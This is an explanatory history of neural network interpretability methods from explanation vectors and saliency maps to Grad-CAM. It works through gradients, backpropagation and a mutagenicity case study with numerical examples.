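# From explanation vectors and saliency maps to circuits: how neural network interpretability changed, 2010 to 2026

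## What it means to ask a neural network why

Neural network interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute and why they give the outputs they do. It is needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose the data, the training procedure and the overall shape of the network, and an algorithm then sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Nobody writes down the rule that a network uses to tell, for example, dogs from ships.

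Since about 2010, researchers have tried to recover the missing rule in different ways. Some trace a single prediction back to the parts of the input that influenced it. Others synthesise images that excite a chosen part of the network, or break the network into pieces and study the connections between them. These approaches share much of their mathematics, and for a while they shared names, so it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. The shared mathematics is mostly the gradient, which can be explained with a small image classifier.

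### From pixels to scores

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its prediction. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A classifier with ten classes turns those 3,072 numbers into ten scores.

Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, shrink this to a case that fits on one line. Their image has four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and there are three classes: cat, dog and ship. To get the dog score, multiply each pixel by its own number (a weight), add up the results, and add a constant (the bias):

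$$1.5 \times 56 + 1.3 \times 231 + 2.1 \times 24 + 0.0 \times 2 + 3.2 = 437.9$$

Cat and ship have their own weights and biases, which give scores of −96.8 and 60.75. (The slide prints 61.95 for ship, which leaves out the bias.) The prediction is dog, by a wide margin.

This is a linear classifier, the simplest kind. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple non-linear function. In most of the image networks in this history, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a non-linear function, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, no more powerful than the four-pixel example. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. Activations change with every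 image, even though the weights are fixed after training.

Most of the image classifiers in the following sections are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image rather than connecting every neuron to every pixel. It computes the same weighted sum at each position, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 5 by 5 filter with 75 weights and a bias, applied at 28 by 28 positions on a 32 by 32 colour image. Filters in the first layer often respond to edges and contrasting colours, and filters in deeper layers to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, when transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, began to displace them.

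The raw class scores, also known as logits, can be any size and can be negative. To read them as probabilities, practitioners pass them through a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class *c* and $P_c$ is its probability. *Backpropagation* (Krishna and Pratt, 2026) works through an example with three logits, 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. Exponentiating them gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each result by their sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00.

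An explanation of a class's score can differ from an explanation of its probability, because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores. Suppose somebody alters the image so that the first class's score drops from 3.2 to 0 while the second's stays at 5.1. The probability of the second class rises from 0.87 to 0.99, although its own score has not changed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for images that represent a class. They maximised the score before softmax, because a search that maximises the probability can succeed by making the other classes unlikely, and they report that images optimised for the probability were not visually prominent. *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in Distill, also reports that maximising scores gives better images, but it leaves the reason open, since softmax may simply be hard to optimise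 through.

### The gradient, and how to get it cheaply

The gradient of an output with respect to an input measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. When there are many inputs, the gradient is a list with one number for each. In the four-pixel classifier, the gradient of the dog score is the row of dog weights: 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0. Raising the third pixel from 24 to 25 therefore increases the dog score by 2.1, while changing the fourth pixel does not affect it.

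For a linear classifier, that list is the same for every image. In a deep network the list varies between images, because different images push different ReLUs above or below zero, and a neuron that outputs zero passes nothing on. The gradient therefore describes how the network responds to small changes to this image, and it may be a poor guide to a large change, such as painting a black square over the dog's head.

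The 2010 explanation vectors use the gradient of the probability and the 2013 saliency maps use the gradient of the score, so they don't measure quite the same thing. In the four-pixel example, the dog score is so far ahead of the other two that the dog probability is practically 1, and no small change to any pixel will shift it noticeably. The gradient of the probability is therefore close to zero for every pixel, while the gradient of the score is still 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0.

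One could estimate a gradient by changing one input slightly, running the network again, recording the change in the output, and repeating this for every input. A small image with 3,072 input values would require 3,072 extra runs. Backpropagation computes all 3,072 derivatives in a single backward pass. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) demonstrates the method on the function $f = (x + y) \times z$, with *x* = −2, *y* = 5 and *z* = −4.

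The forward pass computes the sum first, *q* = *x* + *y* = 3, and then the product, *f* = 3 × (−4) = −12. The backward pass works from the output towards the inputs. At the multiplication, a small change in *q* changes *f* by *z* times as much, so the gradient with respect to *q* is −4. Likewise, the gradient with respect to *z* is *q*, which is 3. At the addition, a change in *x* or *y* changes *q* by the same amount, so the gradients with respect to *x* and *y* are also −4. As a check, if *x* rises from −2 to −1.9, *q* rises to 3.1 and *f* falls to −12.4, a change of −0.4, which is −4 times the change in *x*.

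Each step needs only its own local rule and the number arriving from the step after it, so the procedure scales to networks with billions of weights. The rule for a ReLU passes the gradient through unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and blocks it otherwise.

Engineers mainly use backpropagation to train networks. They compute the gradient of an error measure with respect to the *weights*, then adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Many interpretability methods instead keep the weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the *input* pixels. Any framework that can train a network can already do this, which is probably a major reason gradient-based explanations spread so quickly.

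### Three questions about one dog

When a network gives "dog" its highest score for a photograph of a dog on a lawn, asking why means choosing a calculation to run on the network. At least three such calculations are worth distinguishing.

The first question, called attribution, is which parts of a particular photograph mattered for the dog score. The answer is a number for each pixel, usually drawn as an image. Simonyan and colleagues use the size of the gradient at each pixel, which they describe as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. They expect these pixels to lie on the object. If the pixels with the largest gradients are on the lawn instead, that is a reason to check the training data.

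"Mattered" is ambiguous, though. In the four-pixel example, the third pixel has the largest gradient, 2.1, so the total is most sensitive to a small change in that pixel. But the second pixel supplies the largest share of the total, 300.3 of the 437.9 points, because its value is much higher. The two rankings disagree even in a model with twelve weights, and much of the later argument over attribution methods starts from this ambiguity.

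The second question is what input would make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. The unit can be the dog score at the output or any neuron inside the network. The method, called activation maximization, starts from random noise or a blank image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The result is a synthetic picture of what the unit responds to, and it doesn't explain the network's response to any particular photograph.

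Optimised images can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier also known as InceptionV1, whose optimised image resembles the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the procedure had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the images mostly had fur in common. A real photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture were close to a dog's coat also activated the neuron. It would therefore have been wrong to label the neuron a dog-head detector, as the first image suggested.

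The third question is about mechanism, the steps by which the network gets from pixels to "dog". An answer has to describe the intermediate neurons and the weights between them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives such an answer for part of InceptionV1, where neurons for dog heads draw on earlier neurons for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The paper describes two mirrored pathways running through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and the two then join in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call such a set of neurons and connecting weights a circuit.

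They were somewhat surprised to find it, because a network could more easily detect dog heads by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The difference between the questions matters most here, because on an ordinary photograph of a dog, a network using the jumble and a network using the two pathways might well produce similar attribution maps, both bright around the head. The two networks would respond differently to a picture with the snout in the wrong place. Knowing about the two pathways also does not reveal whether the lawn raised the dog score in this particular photograph.

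Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe input attribution as identifying which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output. They count work as mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and backs causal claims with interventions, such as deleting or replacing an activation and measuring what happens. By that standard, a list of neurons that activate for dogs isn't enough. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) divides the field a little differently. It groups feature attribution with explanations of behaviour, and splits the study of internals into what a network represents and what operations it performs on those representations. Activation maximization falls under representation.

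Different questions can share a technique. Attribution can use a single gradient, and activation maximization uses hundreds in a row. Researchers can also compute attributions for neurons deep inside the network instead of for pixels, and Barez and colleagues note that attribution then starts to overlap with mechanistic work. The terms overlapped too. *Feature Visualization* mentions that some papers had used "feature visualization" as a name for attribution.

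### A chronology, 2009 to 2026

- June 2009: Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent publish a technical report at the University of Montreal that introduces activation maximization.
- December 2009: Baehrens and colleagues post *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), the source of explanation vectors. The journal version follows in 2010.
- 2013: Simonyan and colleagues compute saliency maps for a deep convolutional network.
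- 2016 and 2017: the attribution methods LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients appear, and explainable AI becomes a large field.
- November 2017: *Feature Visualization* collects the methods for making readable images of what excites a neuron. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announces the sequel the following March, on how those neurons connect to the network's output.
- 2018: randomization tests show that some saliency methods barely depend on the model. Hidden cues in training data and experiments with human users raise further questions about what attributions tell anyone.
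- March 2020: Olah and colleagues publish *Zoom In*. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, continue the work on curve detectors.
- 2023 and 2024: sparse autoencoders extract features from language models, and gradient attribution returns as a tool for tracing computation inside them.
- 2025 and 2026: researchers apply randomization tests to sparse autoencoders.

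## The 2010 explanation vectors: why a molecule is predicted to cause mutations

Drug chemists often start from a promising compound and modify it to remove an unwanted property, such as a tendency to cause mutations in DNA. They need to know which part of the molecule to change, but a classifier that only labels the compound "mutagenic" doesn't identify that part. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, David Baehrens, Timon Schroeter and colleagues proposed getting this information from the gradient of the predicted probability, which they called an explanation vector.

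The 2010 experiments used older kinds of classifier, not neural networks. Some of these classifiers were then among the best available for drug discovery. But the definition of an explanation vector requires only a probability with a gradient, so it applies equally well to deep networks, and the saliency maps of 2013 are closely related to it.

### One ranking for a whole dataset

At the time, the usual way to find out what a classifier relied on was feature selection, which ranks inputs by how useful they are across the whole training set. Neural network researchers took a similar approach. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a network on 64 brain scans of eight people to predict how frequently they were moving their eyes. They scored each point in the brain by how much the network's training error would rise without it, and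 the visual cortex stood out. Unlike later saliency maps for images, theirs was a single map for all 64 scans, so it couldn't explain the prediction for any one of them.

A single ranking of features can hide differences between cases. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, so enlarging the petals makes a *setosa* more like *versicolor* and a *virginica* less like it. These two effects can cancel when averaged, even though petal size is the most important feature for both species.

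The paper overstates its case when it describes decision trees as the only classifiers that could explain single cases, since its own account of related work includes other methods. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, and the results of those tests explain the prediction. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko explained single predictions of other classifiers by omitting features and measuring how much the output changed. Erik Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed doing this for every subset of features, which would mean about 5.6 × 10⁴² subsets for the 142 features of the mutagenicity study. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) reduced the computation by sampling. It appeared in the same volume of the same journal as the explanation vectors paper.

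Sensitivity analysis, which means making small changes to the inputs and observing the output, was older still. In 1991 Klimasauskas, in *Neural Nets Tell Why*, gave the example of a network that scores credit applications and refuses those below 0.5. For an applicant who scores 0.3, raising income by 10% lifts the score to 0.6, cutting expenses by 10% lifts it to 0.4, and owning a home instead of renting lifts it to only 0.31. Low income is therefore the main reason for the refusal. Baehrens and colleagues do not cite this article, but their idea is very close. They used an exact derivative instead of small changes and, more importantly, tried the result on a problem where chemists already knew some of the answers.

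### The gradient of a probability

Suppose there are two classes, and *p*(*x*) is the predicted probability of the positive one, such as "mutagenic". The explanation vector at a data point $x_0$ is

$$\eta_p(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x = x_0}$$

The sign of each entry shows whether slightly increasing that feature raises or lowers the probability, and its absolute value shows how strongly. With more than two classes, Baehrens and colleagues take the gradient of the probability that the predicted class is wrong, which reverses the signs.

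For example, take a model with two features and $p = \text{sigmoid}(2x_1 - x_2)$, where the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Its gradient is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p) \times (2, -1)$$

At the point (1, 1), *p* is 0.73 and the explanation vector is about (0.39, −0.20). Raising the first feature by 0.1 should therefore raise *p* by about 0.039, and the actual increase is 0.037.

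At the point (5, 1), *p* is 0.9999 and the vector is about (0.0002, −0.0001). The probability is much closer to 1 than before because the first feature is high, yet the vector is almost zero. As with the dog probability in the four-pixel classifier, *p* is so close to 1 that small changes in the features barely affect it. A large change still does, and reducing the first feature from 5 to 0 lowers the probability to 0.27.

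Klimasauskas had already noticed that his network's output was sensitive to an input only near a border between classes. He warned that an input may be important even if small changes to it have no effect, and suggested making the change bigger until the output moved. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method, deals with the problem by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline.

In the sigmoid example, the two entries keep their ratio of 2 to −1 even at (5, 1), so the vector still ranks the features correctly. But the vector is much shorter there than at points where the predicted probability is near 0.5, so cases near 0.5 will dominate an average of explanation vectors over many cases.

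Even the ratio is lost when the gradient is zero. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a row, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two. Only horizontal position, $x_1$, determines the class, but at the centre of the middle cluster the probability of its class is at a maximum, so the gradient is zero. Their remedy is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measures curvature. If the probability of the middle class is $e^{-x_1^2}$, then at $x_1 = 0$ the probability of the *other* class has a second derivative of 2 along $x_1$ and 0 along $x_2$. The Hessian therefore picks out $x_1$, but it cannot give a sign, because moving left and moving right both lead out of the cluster. If the probability is completely flat around a point, the second derivatives are also zero and the remedy fails.

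Baehrens and colleagues also count it as an advantage that their vectors allow changes in any direction, meaning any weighted combination of features, whereas earlier methods varied one feature at a time or left out a set of them. The advantage is smaller than it seems, because for very small steps the effect of a combined change is just the sum of the separate effects. A single gradient therefore can't show that two features matter only in combination.

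### Classifiers that give only a label

A support vector machine, one of the most popular classifiers of the 2000s, outputs a number whose sign decides the class, rather than a probability. With a common choice of settings, this number approaches zero far from the data, so its gradient there can point the wrong way.

Baehrens and colleagues therefore fit a smooth stand-in, known as a Parzen window estimate, that imitates the classifier's labels. They place a bell-shaped bump of width σ on every training point $x_i$. Let $B_c(x)$ be the combined height, at *x*, of the bumps on points that the classifier assigns to class *c*. The estimated probability of that class is its share of the total height:

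$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{B_c(x)}{\sum_k B_k(x)}, \qquad B_c(x) = \sum_{x_i \text{ in class } c} e^{-\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The explanation depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Suppose there are two training points, one of class A at 0 and one of class B at 2. At 0.5, a width of 1 gives class B a probability of 0.27 and a gradient of 0.39. A width of 0.1 makes both practically zero. The narrower bumps imitate a hard switch between the classes more accurately, but a gradient so close to zero can't explain the prediction.

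The same thing happened with a support vector machine in the paper's appendix. The width that best matched its labels, 0.00069, gave explanation vectors of zero everywhere except near the class borders. A width of 0.1 gave useful vectors further inside each class, while a width of 1.0 made some of them point in the wrong direction. Baehrens and colleagues prefer 0.1, accepting a less accurate stand-in for the classifier to get a more informative explanation. The stand-in also depends only on the classifier's labels, so two classifiers that label every point alike get identical explanations, even if they work differently inside.

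Baehrens and colleagues tried the stand-in on handwritten digits, with a support vector machine that told twos from eights in images of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained the machine on 47 twos and 53 eights, and it got 5% of the test images wrong. The stand-in disagreed with it on 2%. They drew each explanation vector as an image and added it to the digit in equal steps. For some twos, the vector contained the missing strokes of an eight, and adding it turned the two into an eight. Some eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay well inside the group of eights. The vectors were less distinct on the test images than on the training images.

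### Molecules that cause mutations

The main experiment used data from *Benchmark Data Set for in Silico Prediction of Ames Mutagenicity* (Hansen, Mika and colleagues, 2009). In the Ames test, researchers expose *Salmonella* bacteria to a compound. The bacteria need the amino acid histidine to grow, but certain mutations let them grow without it. If colonies appear on a medium with little histidine, the compound has caused mutations. Researchers repeat the test with mammalian enzymes because many chemicals become harmful only after the body processes them. TU Berlin's *Data Set Characteristics Version 2* lists 6,512 compounds, of which 3,503 are mutagenic and 3,009 are not.

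Baehrens and colleagues described each compound by 142 numbers that count how often particular substructures occur in it. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds and tested it on the other 4,512. This kind of classifier bases its prediction on how similar a new compound is to each training compound. It outputs a probability whose gradient can be computed exactly, so they didn't need the stand-in. The area under the curve was 84%, meaning the model gives a random mutagenic compound a higher probability than a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

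A 2005 paper by Jeroen Kazius, Ross McGuire and Roberta Bursi had already listed toxicophores, substructures that cause mutagenicity. Ten of them, including epoxides, aziridines and aromatic nitro groups, were among the model's 142 features. Another five features were detoxicophores, such as sulfonamides and carboxylic acids, which can cancel the effect of certain toxicophores. The model's training data did not label which substructures were dangerous, but across the test compounds, nine of the ten toxicophores had mostly positive gradients and all five detoxicophores had mostly negative ones.

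To test whether a chemist could have found these groups without the list, Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 features by their average gradient. Nine toxicophores came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138, close to the lowest possible mean of 140. The exception was aromatic nitrosamine, at rank 81. Very few compounds contain it, and too few of those were in the training set. The overall results held on ten other random splits of the data.

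The paper concludes that its method could have discovered the established knowledge about both kinds of substructure. That seems right for the detoxicophores but more doubtful for the toxicophores. If the nine toxicophore features had filled the top nine places, their mean rank would have been 5. Their actual mean rank was higher, so other substructures must have been mixed in with them, and a chemist with only the ranking would have had a list of candidates to test.

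The case for explaining single compounds rests mostly on steroids, a family of molecules with four fused carbon rings that includes many hormones. Epoxides usually make a molecule mutagenic, and almost all the non-steroids containing one had positive gradients for that feature, while almost all the steroids containing one had gradients just below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic, so the model had learned a real exception. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have marked epoxides as a risk in steroids too. The paper presents this as a discovery made with explanation vectors, but Baehrens and colleagues had taken care to balance the steroids when they split the data, so they probably already suspected that this class was unusual. They found a weaker effect of the same kind for aliphatic nitrosamine, and believed nobody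 had yet discussed this effect in the pharmaceutical literature.

An explanation vector describes how small changes to a molecule would raise or lower its predicted probability of being mutagenic, which doesn't quite explain why the molecule is predicted to be mutagenic. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) classes the 2010 study, which Müller co-wrote, as sensitivity analysis. In its example of a network that detects cars, sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than "what makes this image a car?". Likewise, a molecule with no epoxide still has an entry for epoxides in its explanation vector. That entry can't be a reason for the prediction, but a chemist can take it as a warning not to add one. This is arguably more useful to somebody modifying a drug, although a gradient describes a tiny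 change in a count and chemists can only add or remove whole groups.

### Chemistry as a check

Baehrens and colleagues call the comparison with known toxicophores a "sanity check". It tests the model and the explanations at once, so a mismatch could come from either. The mismatch for aromatic nitrosamine came from the model, which had seen too few examples, and the small gradients correctly reflected that. The paper repeatedly stresses that gradients explain the model, whether or not the model is right about the world. In one demonstration, a linear classifier is trained on a triangular class, which it cannot represent, and the explanation vectors follow its mistaken boundary. In another, a single outlier distorts the nearby gradients even more than the predictions. For that case, the paper suggests averaging the gradients over a small neighbourhood.

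The check was also less independent than it looks, because the list of toxicophores and the model partly reflect the same experiments. According to TU Berlin, 2,224 of the 6,512 compounds came from the same 2005 paper as the list. This overlap weakens the claim that explanation vectors could have discovered the toxicophores from scratch. It matters less for judging whether the vectors reveal what the model learned, since the model could have learned any pattern in the shared data.

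Chemists already knew whether each of fifteen substructures made a molecule more or less likely to cause mutations, so the explanation vectors could be checked against that knowledge and found wrong. No such list exists for pixels, so Baehrens and colleagues could only look at the explanations for digits and judge whether the strokes made sense. Most later work on images had the same problem. Knowing that a photograph shows a dog doesn't establish which pixels a network used to recognise it, and a map that highlights the dog will look right to most people whether or not the network used those pixels.

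## The 2013 saliency map and its variants

In December 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to a deep network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The network was trained on the 1.2 million training images of ILSVRC-2013, that year's edition of an annual image recognition competition. For each photograph, they drew the gradient of the class score as a picture with one brightness value per pixel, which they called a class saliency map. They credited the 2010 explanation vectors paper with "a similar technique".

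### From a linear score to a picture

The argument starts from a linear classifier, where the score of class *c* for an image *I* is

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

This generalizes the four-pixel classifier. Simonyan and colleagues use the absolute value of a pixel's weight as its importance, so they measure how sensitive the score is to that pixel rather than how much the pixel contributes to the score.

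Close to a particular image $I_0$, a linear formula can also approximate the score of a deep network. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

The weights *w* are now the gradient at $I_0$, and *b* is the constant that makes both sides equal there.

For example, a network with two input pixels might compute the score $S = 3\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + x_2$. At the image (2, 1) the score is 4 and the gradient is (3, −2), so the approximation is $3x_1 - 2x_2$. If the second pixel rises to 1.5, both formulas give 3. If it rises to 4, the ReLU (the max term) outputs 0, and the true score is 4 while the approximation gives −2. In a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, the approximation is exact until some ReLU switches on or off. A deep network has so many ReLUs that even a very small change to the image can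 switch one on or off.

A colour image has three gradient entries per pixel, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each and keep the largest:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Here *i* and *j* give the pixel's position and *k* its colour channel. A pixel with entries of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 therefore gets a value of 0.7. One backward pass computes the entries for every pixel. The published maps are averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

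Taking absolute values discards the sign, which in the mutagenicity study had shown chemists whether a substructure raised or lowered the risk. The sign is less useful in photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball, whose gradient is negative when it is dark on a bright background and positive when it is bright on a dark one. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, but that signs were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

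### Finding objects without box labels

Simonyan and colleagues also entered their maps in the competition's localization task. For each image, an entrant names five classes and draws a box for each. The image counts as an error unless at least one of the five guesses has the right class and a box that overlaps the true box enough.

A saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used colour to find the rest before drawing a box around it. They took the brightest 5% of the map's pixels as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background. The GraphCut segmentation algorithm then divided the photograph by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground.

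The method had an error of 46.4% on the test set, although its network was trained without bounding boxes. The winner, which was trained with them, had an error of 29.9%. The group's entry from the year before was also trained with boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset, but it used older techniques, so the improvement may come more from the deep network than from the saliency maps. Misclassification probably accounts for much of the 46.4%, since the paper's network left the correct class out of its top five predictions for 17.7% of validation images.

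The result shows that the largest gradients fall on the object often enough for colour segmentation to find the rest of the object. It is weaker evidence that the map is accurate at individual pixels, because GraphCut can produce a good bounding box from a rather poor map.

### Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation

A month earlier, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) had described another way of running a network backwards, to show what pattern in a photograph had activated a chosen neuron. Zeiler and Fergus set all other activations in that neuron's layer to zero, then sent the remaining activation back to the pixels through what they called a deconvolutional network.

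This backward pass reverses each operation of the original network. Many convolutional networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region. Zeiler and Fergus recorded the location of each maximum in what they called switches, and used these to put the signal back in the same place. They then applied a ReLU to keep the signal positive and passed it through flipped versions of the layer's filters. They repeated these steps for each layer until they reached the pixels.

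In one case, a set of photographs that strongly activated the same filter seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the filter was responding to grass in the background. Reconstructions from a leading network also showed that its first layer largely missed patterns of medium fineness and that its second layer contained artefacts. Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four, which made the network more accurate.

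Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure handles filters and max pooling the same way as backpropagation of the gradient, and differs only at the ReLU step. Backpropagation sets the signal to zero at neurons whose forward input was negative, while the deconvolutional network sets it to zero wherever the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward input.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two conditions in a method called guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal if either the forward input or the signal itself is negative. They had built a network without max pooling, so there were no switches, and the deconvolutional method produced no recognisable images for the network's higher layers. The table shows what each method passes on at three neurons, where *z* is the forward input to a ReLU and *R* is the signal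 arriving from the layer above.

| | Rule | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input *z* | | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Arriving signal *R* | | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient | pass *R* if *z* > 0 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Deconvolutional network | pass *R* if *R* > 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | pass *R* if *z* > 0 and *R* > 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron A was active, and its signal of −1 means that more activation would lower the score. Only the gradient keeps this information. Neuron B was inactive, so it contributed nothing to the score for this image, but the deconvolutional network still passes on a signal of 4.

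Guided backpropagation gives the cleanest pictures because, at every ReLU, it removes negative signals and keeps only those like the one at neuron C, which was active and supported the chosen output. In an ordinary gradient, positive and negative signals mix at every layer, so neighbouring pixels can end up with very different values. Taking absolute values then makes pixels that lower the score look as bright as those that raise it.

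Guided backpropagation's cleaner pictures do not make it more accurate. Springenberg and colleagues point out that neither guided backpropagation nor the deconvolutional network computes a true gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that both methods also lose the evidence against a class. If a network scores a handwritten 3 as a possible 9, the missing stroke at the upper left should count against the 9, but neither method can show this. The main argument for guided backpropagation in 2014 was its sharper images, but in 2018 researchers found that these images barely changed when the network's weights were random.

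### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

Plain gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered far from the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates with very small changes to the input, although the network might really depend on those pixels. They gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to see. The network's prediction stayed correct throughout, but the gradient at a single pixel changed substantially.

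SmoothGrad therefore makes *n* copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A single ReLU shows the effect. Its gradient is 0 for an input of −0.1 and 1 for an input of 0.1. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the average gradients are about 0.31 and 0.69, so the jump becomes a gradual rise. The 2010 paper had already suggested averaging gradients over a neighbourhood to deal with outliers in the training data.

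Smilkov and colleagues judged by looking at the maps that about 50 copies were enough, with a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Noise of that size is easily visible, so the average reflects the network's behaviour on both grainy pictures and the original. They acknowledged that their explanation was a conjecture and that the noise might sharpen the maps for other reasons, such as by affecting some textures more than others.

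### Grad-CAM: a map from an internal layer

Another weakness of guided backpropagation is that, for a photograph of a dog and a cat, it produces almost the same picture for the dog score as for the cat score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produced clearly different maps for the two scores by stopping the backward pass before it reaches the pixels.

Grad-CAM usually works on the last convolutional layer. Neurons there respond to relatively complex things, such as parts of objects, and the layer still preserves where in the image they occur. Each filter in the layer produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid of activations that was 14 by 14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used. To find out how much filter *k* matters for class *c*, they average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the *Z* positions in the grid:

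$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

They then add up the feature maps, using these averages as weights, and set negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two filters and a grid of 2 by 2. One filter responds to a dog's face at the upper left with an activation of 4, and the other to a cat's ears at the lower right with an activation of 6. If their weights for the dog score are 0.5 and −0.3, then

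$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.3\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1.8\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the map marks only the dog. For the cat score the weights might be −0.2 and 0.6, and the same activations would then give a map that marks only the cat.

Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph produces a smooth blob that indicates a region but not the details within it. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiplied it by the guided backpropagation image and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), also built maps from feature maps but required a particular kind of final layer, whereas Grad-CAM works with most convolutional networks without retraining.

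Grad-CAM already uses an internal layer, and its weights $\alpha_k^c$ measure how much each filter in that layer matters to the prediction. But the sum merges all the filters into a single picture, so a bright patch could come from a filter for fur, ears or the lawn behind the dog. Later researchers working on features and circuits studied each filter separately to find out what it detected.

### How researchers judged the maps

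Most papers judged their maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and checked whether the highlights lay on the object and whether maps for two objects in the same picture differed. They wrote that there was no ground truth to measure against. How good a map looks also depends on how it is drawn. A few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map may be almost black unless the highest values are capped.

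Viewers who judge a map by eye can also reject a correct one. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, a correct map highlights the water, which may well look like a mistake. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues warned that a map shows what the classifier relies on, which need not match human intuition or be part of the object.

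Localization tests score saliency maps with a number instead of relying on a viewer's impression. On the VGG-16 network, Selvaraju and colleagues measured a top-5 localization error of 46.41% for Grad-CAM and 51.46% for the gradient. The Grad-CAM figure is close to the 46.4% from 2013 only by coincidence, since the networks and test images were different. But the same objection applies to localization tests, because the true boxes mark where the object is, not what the network used.

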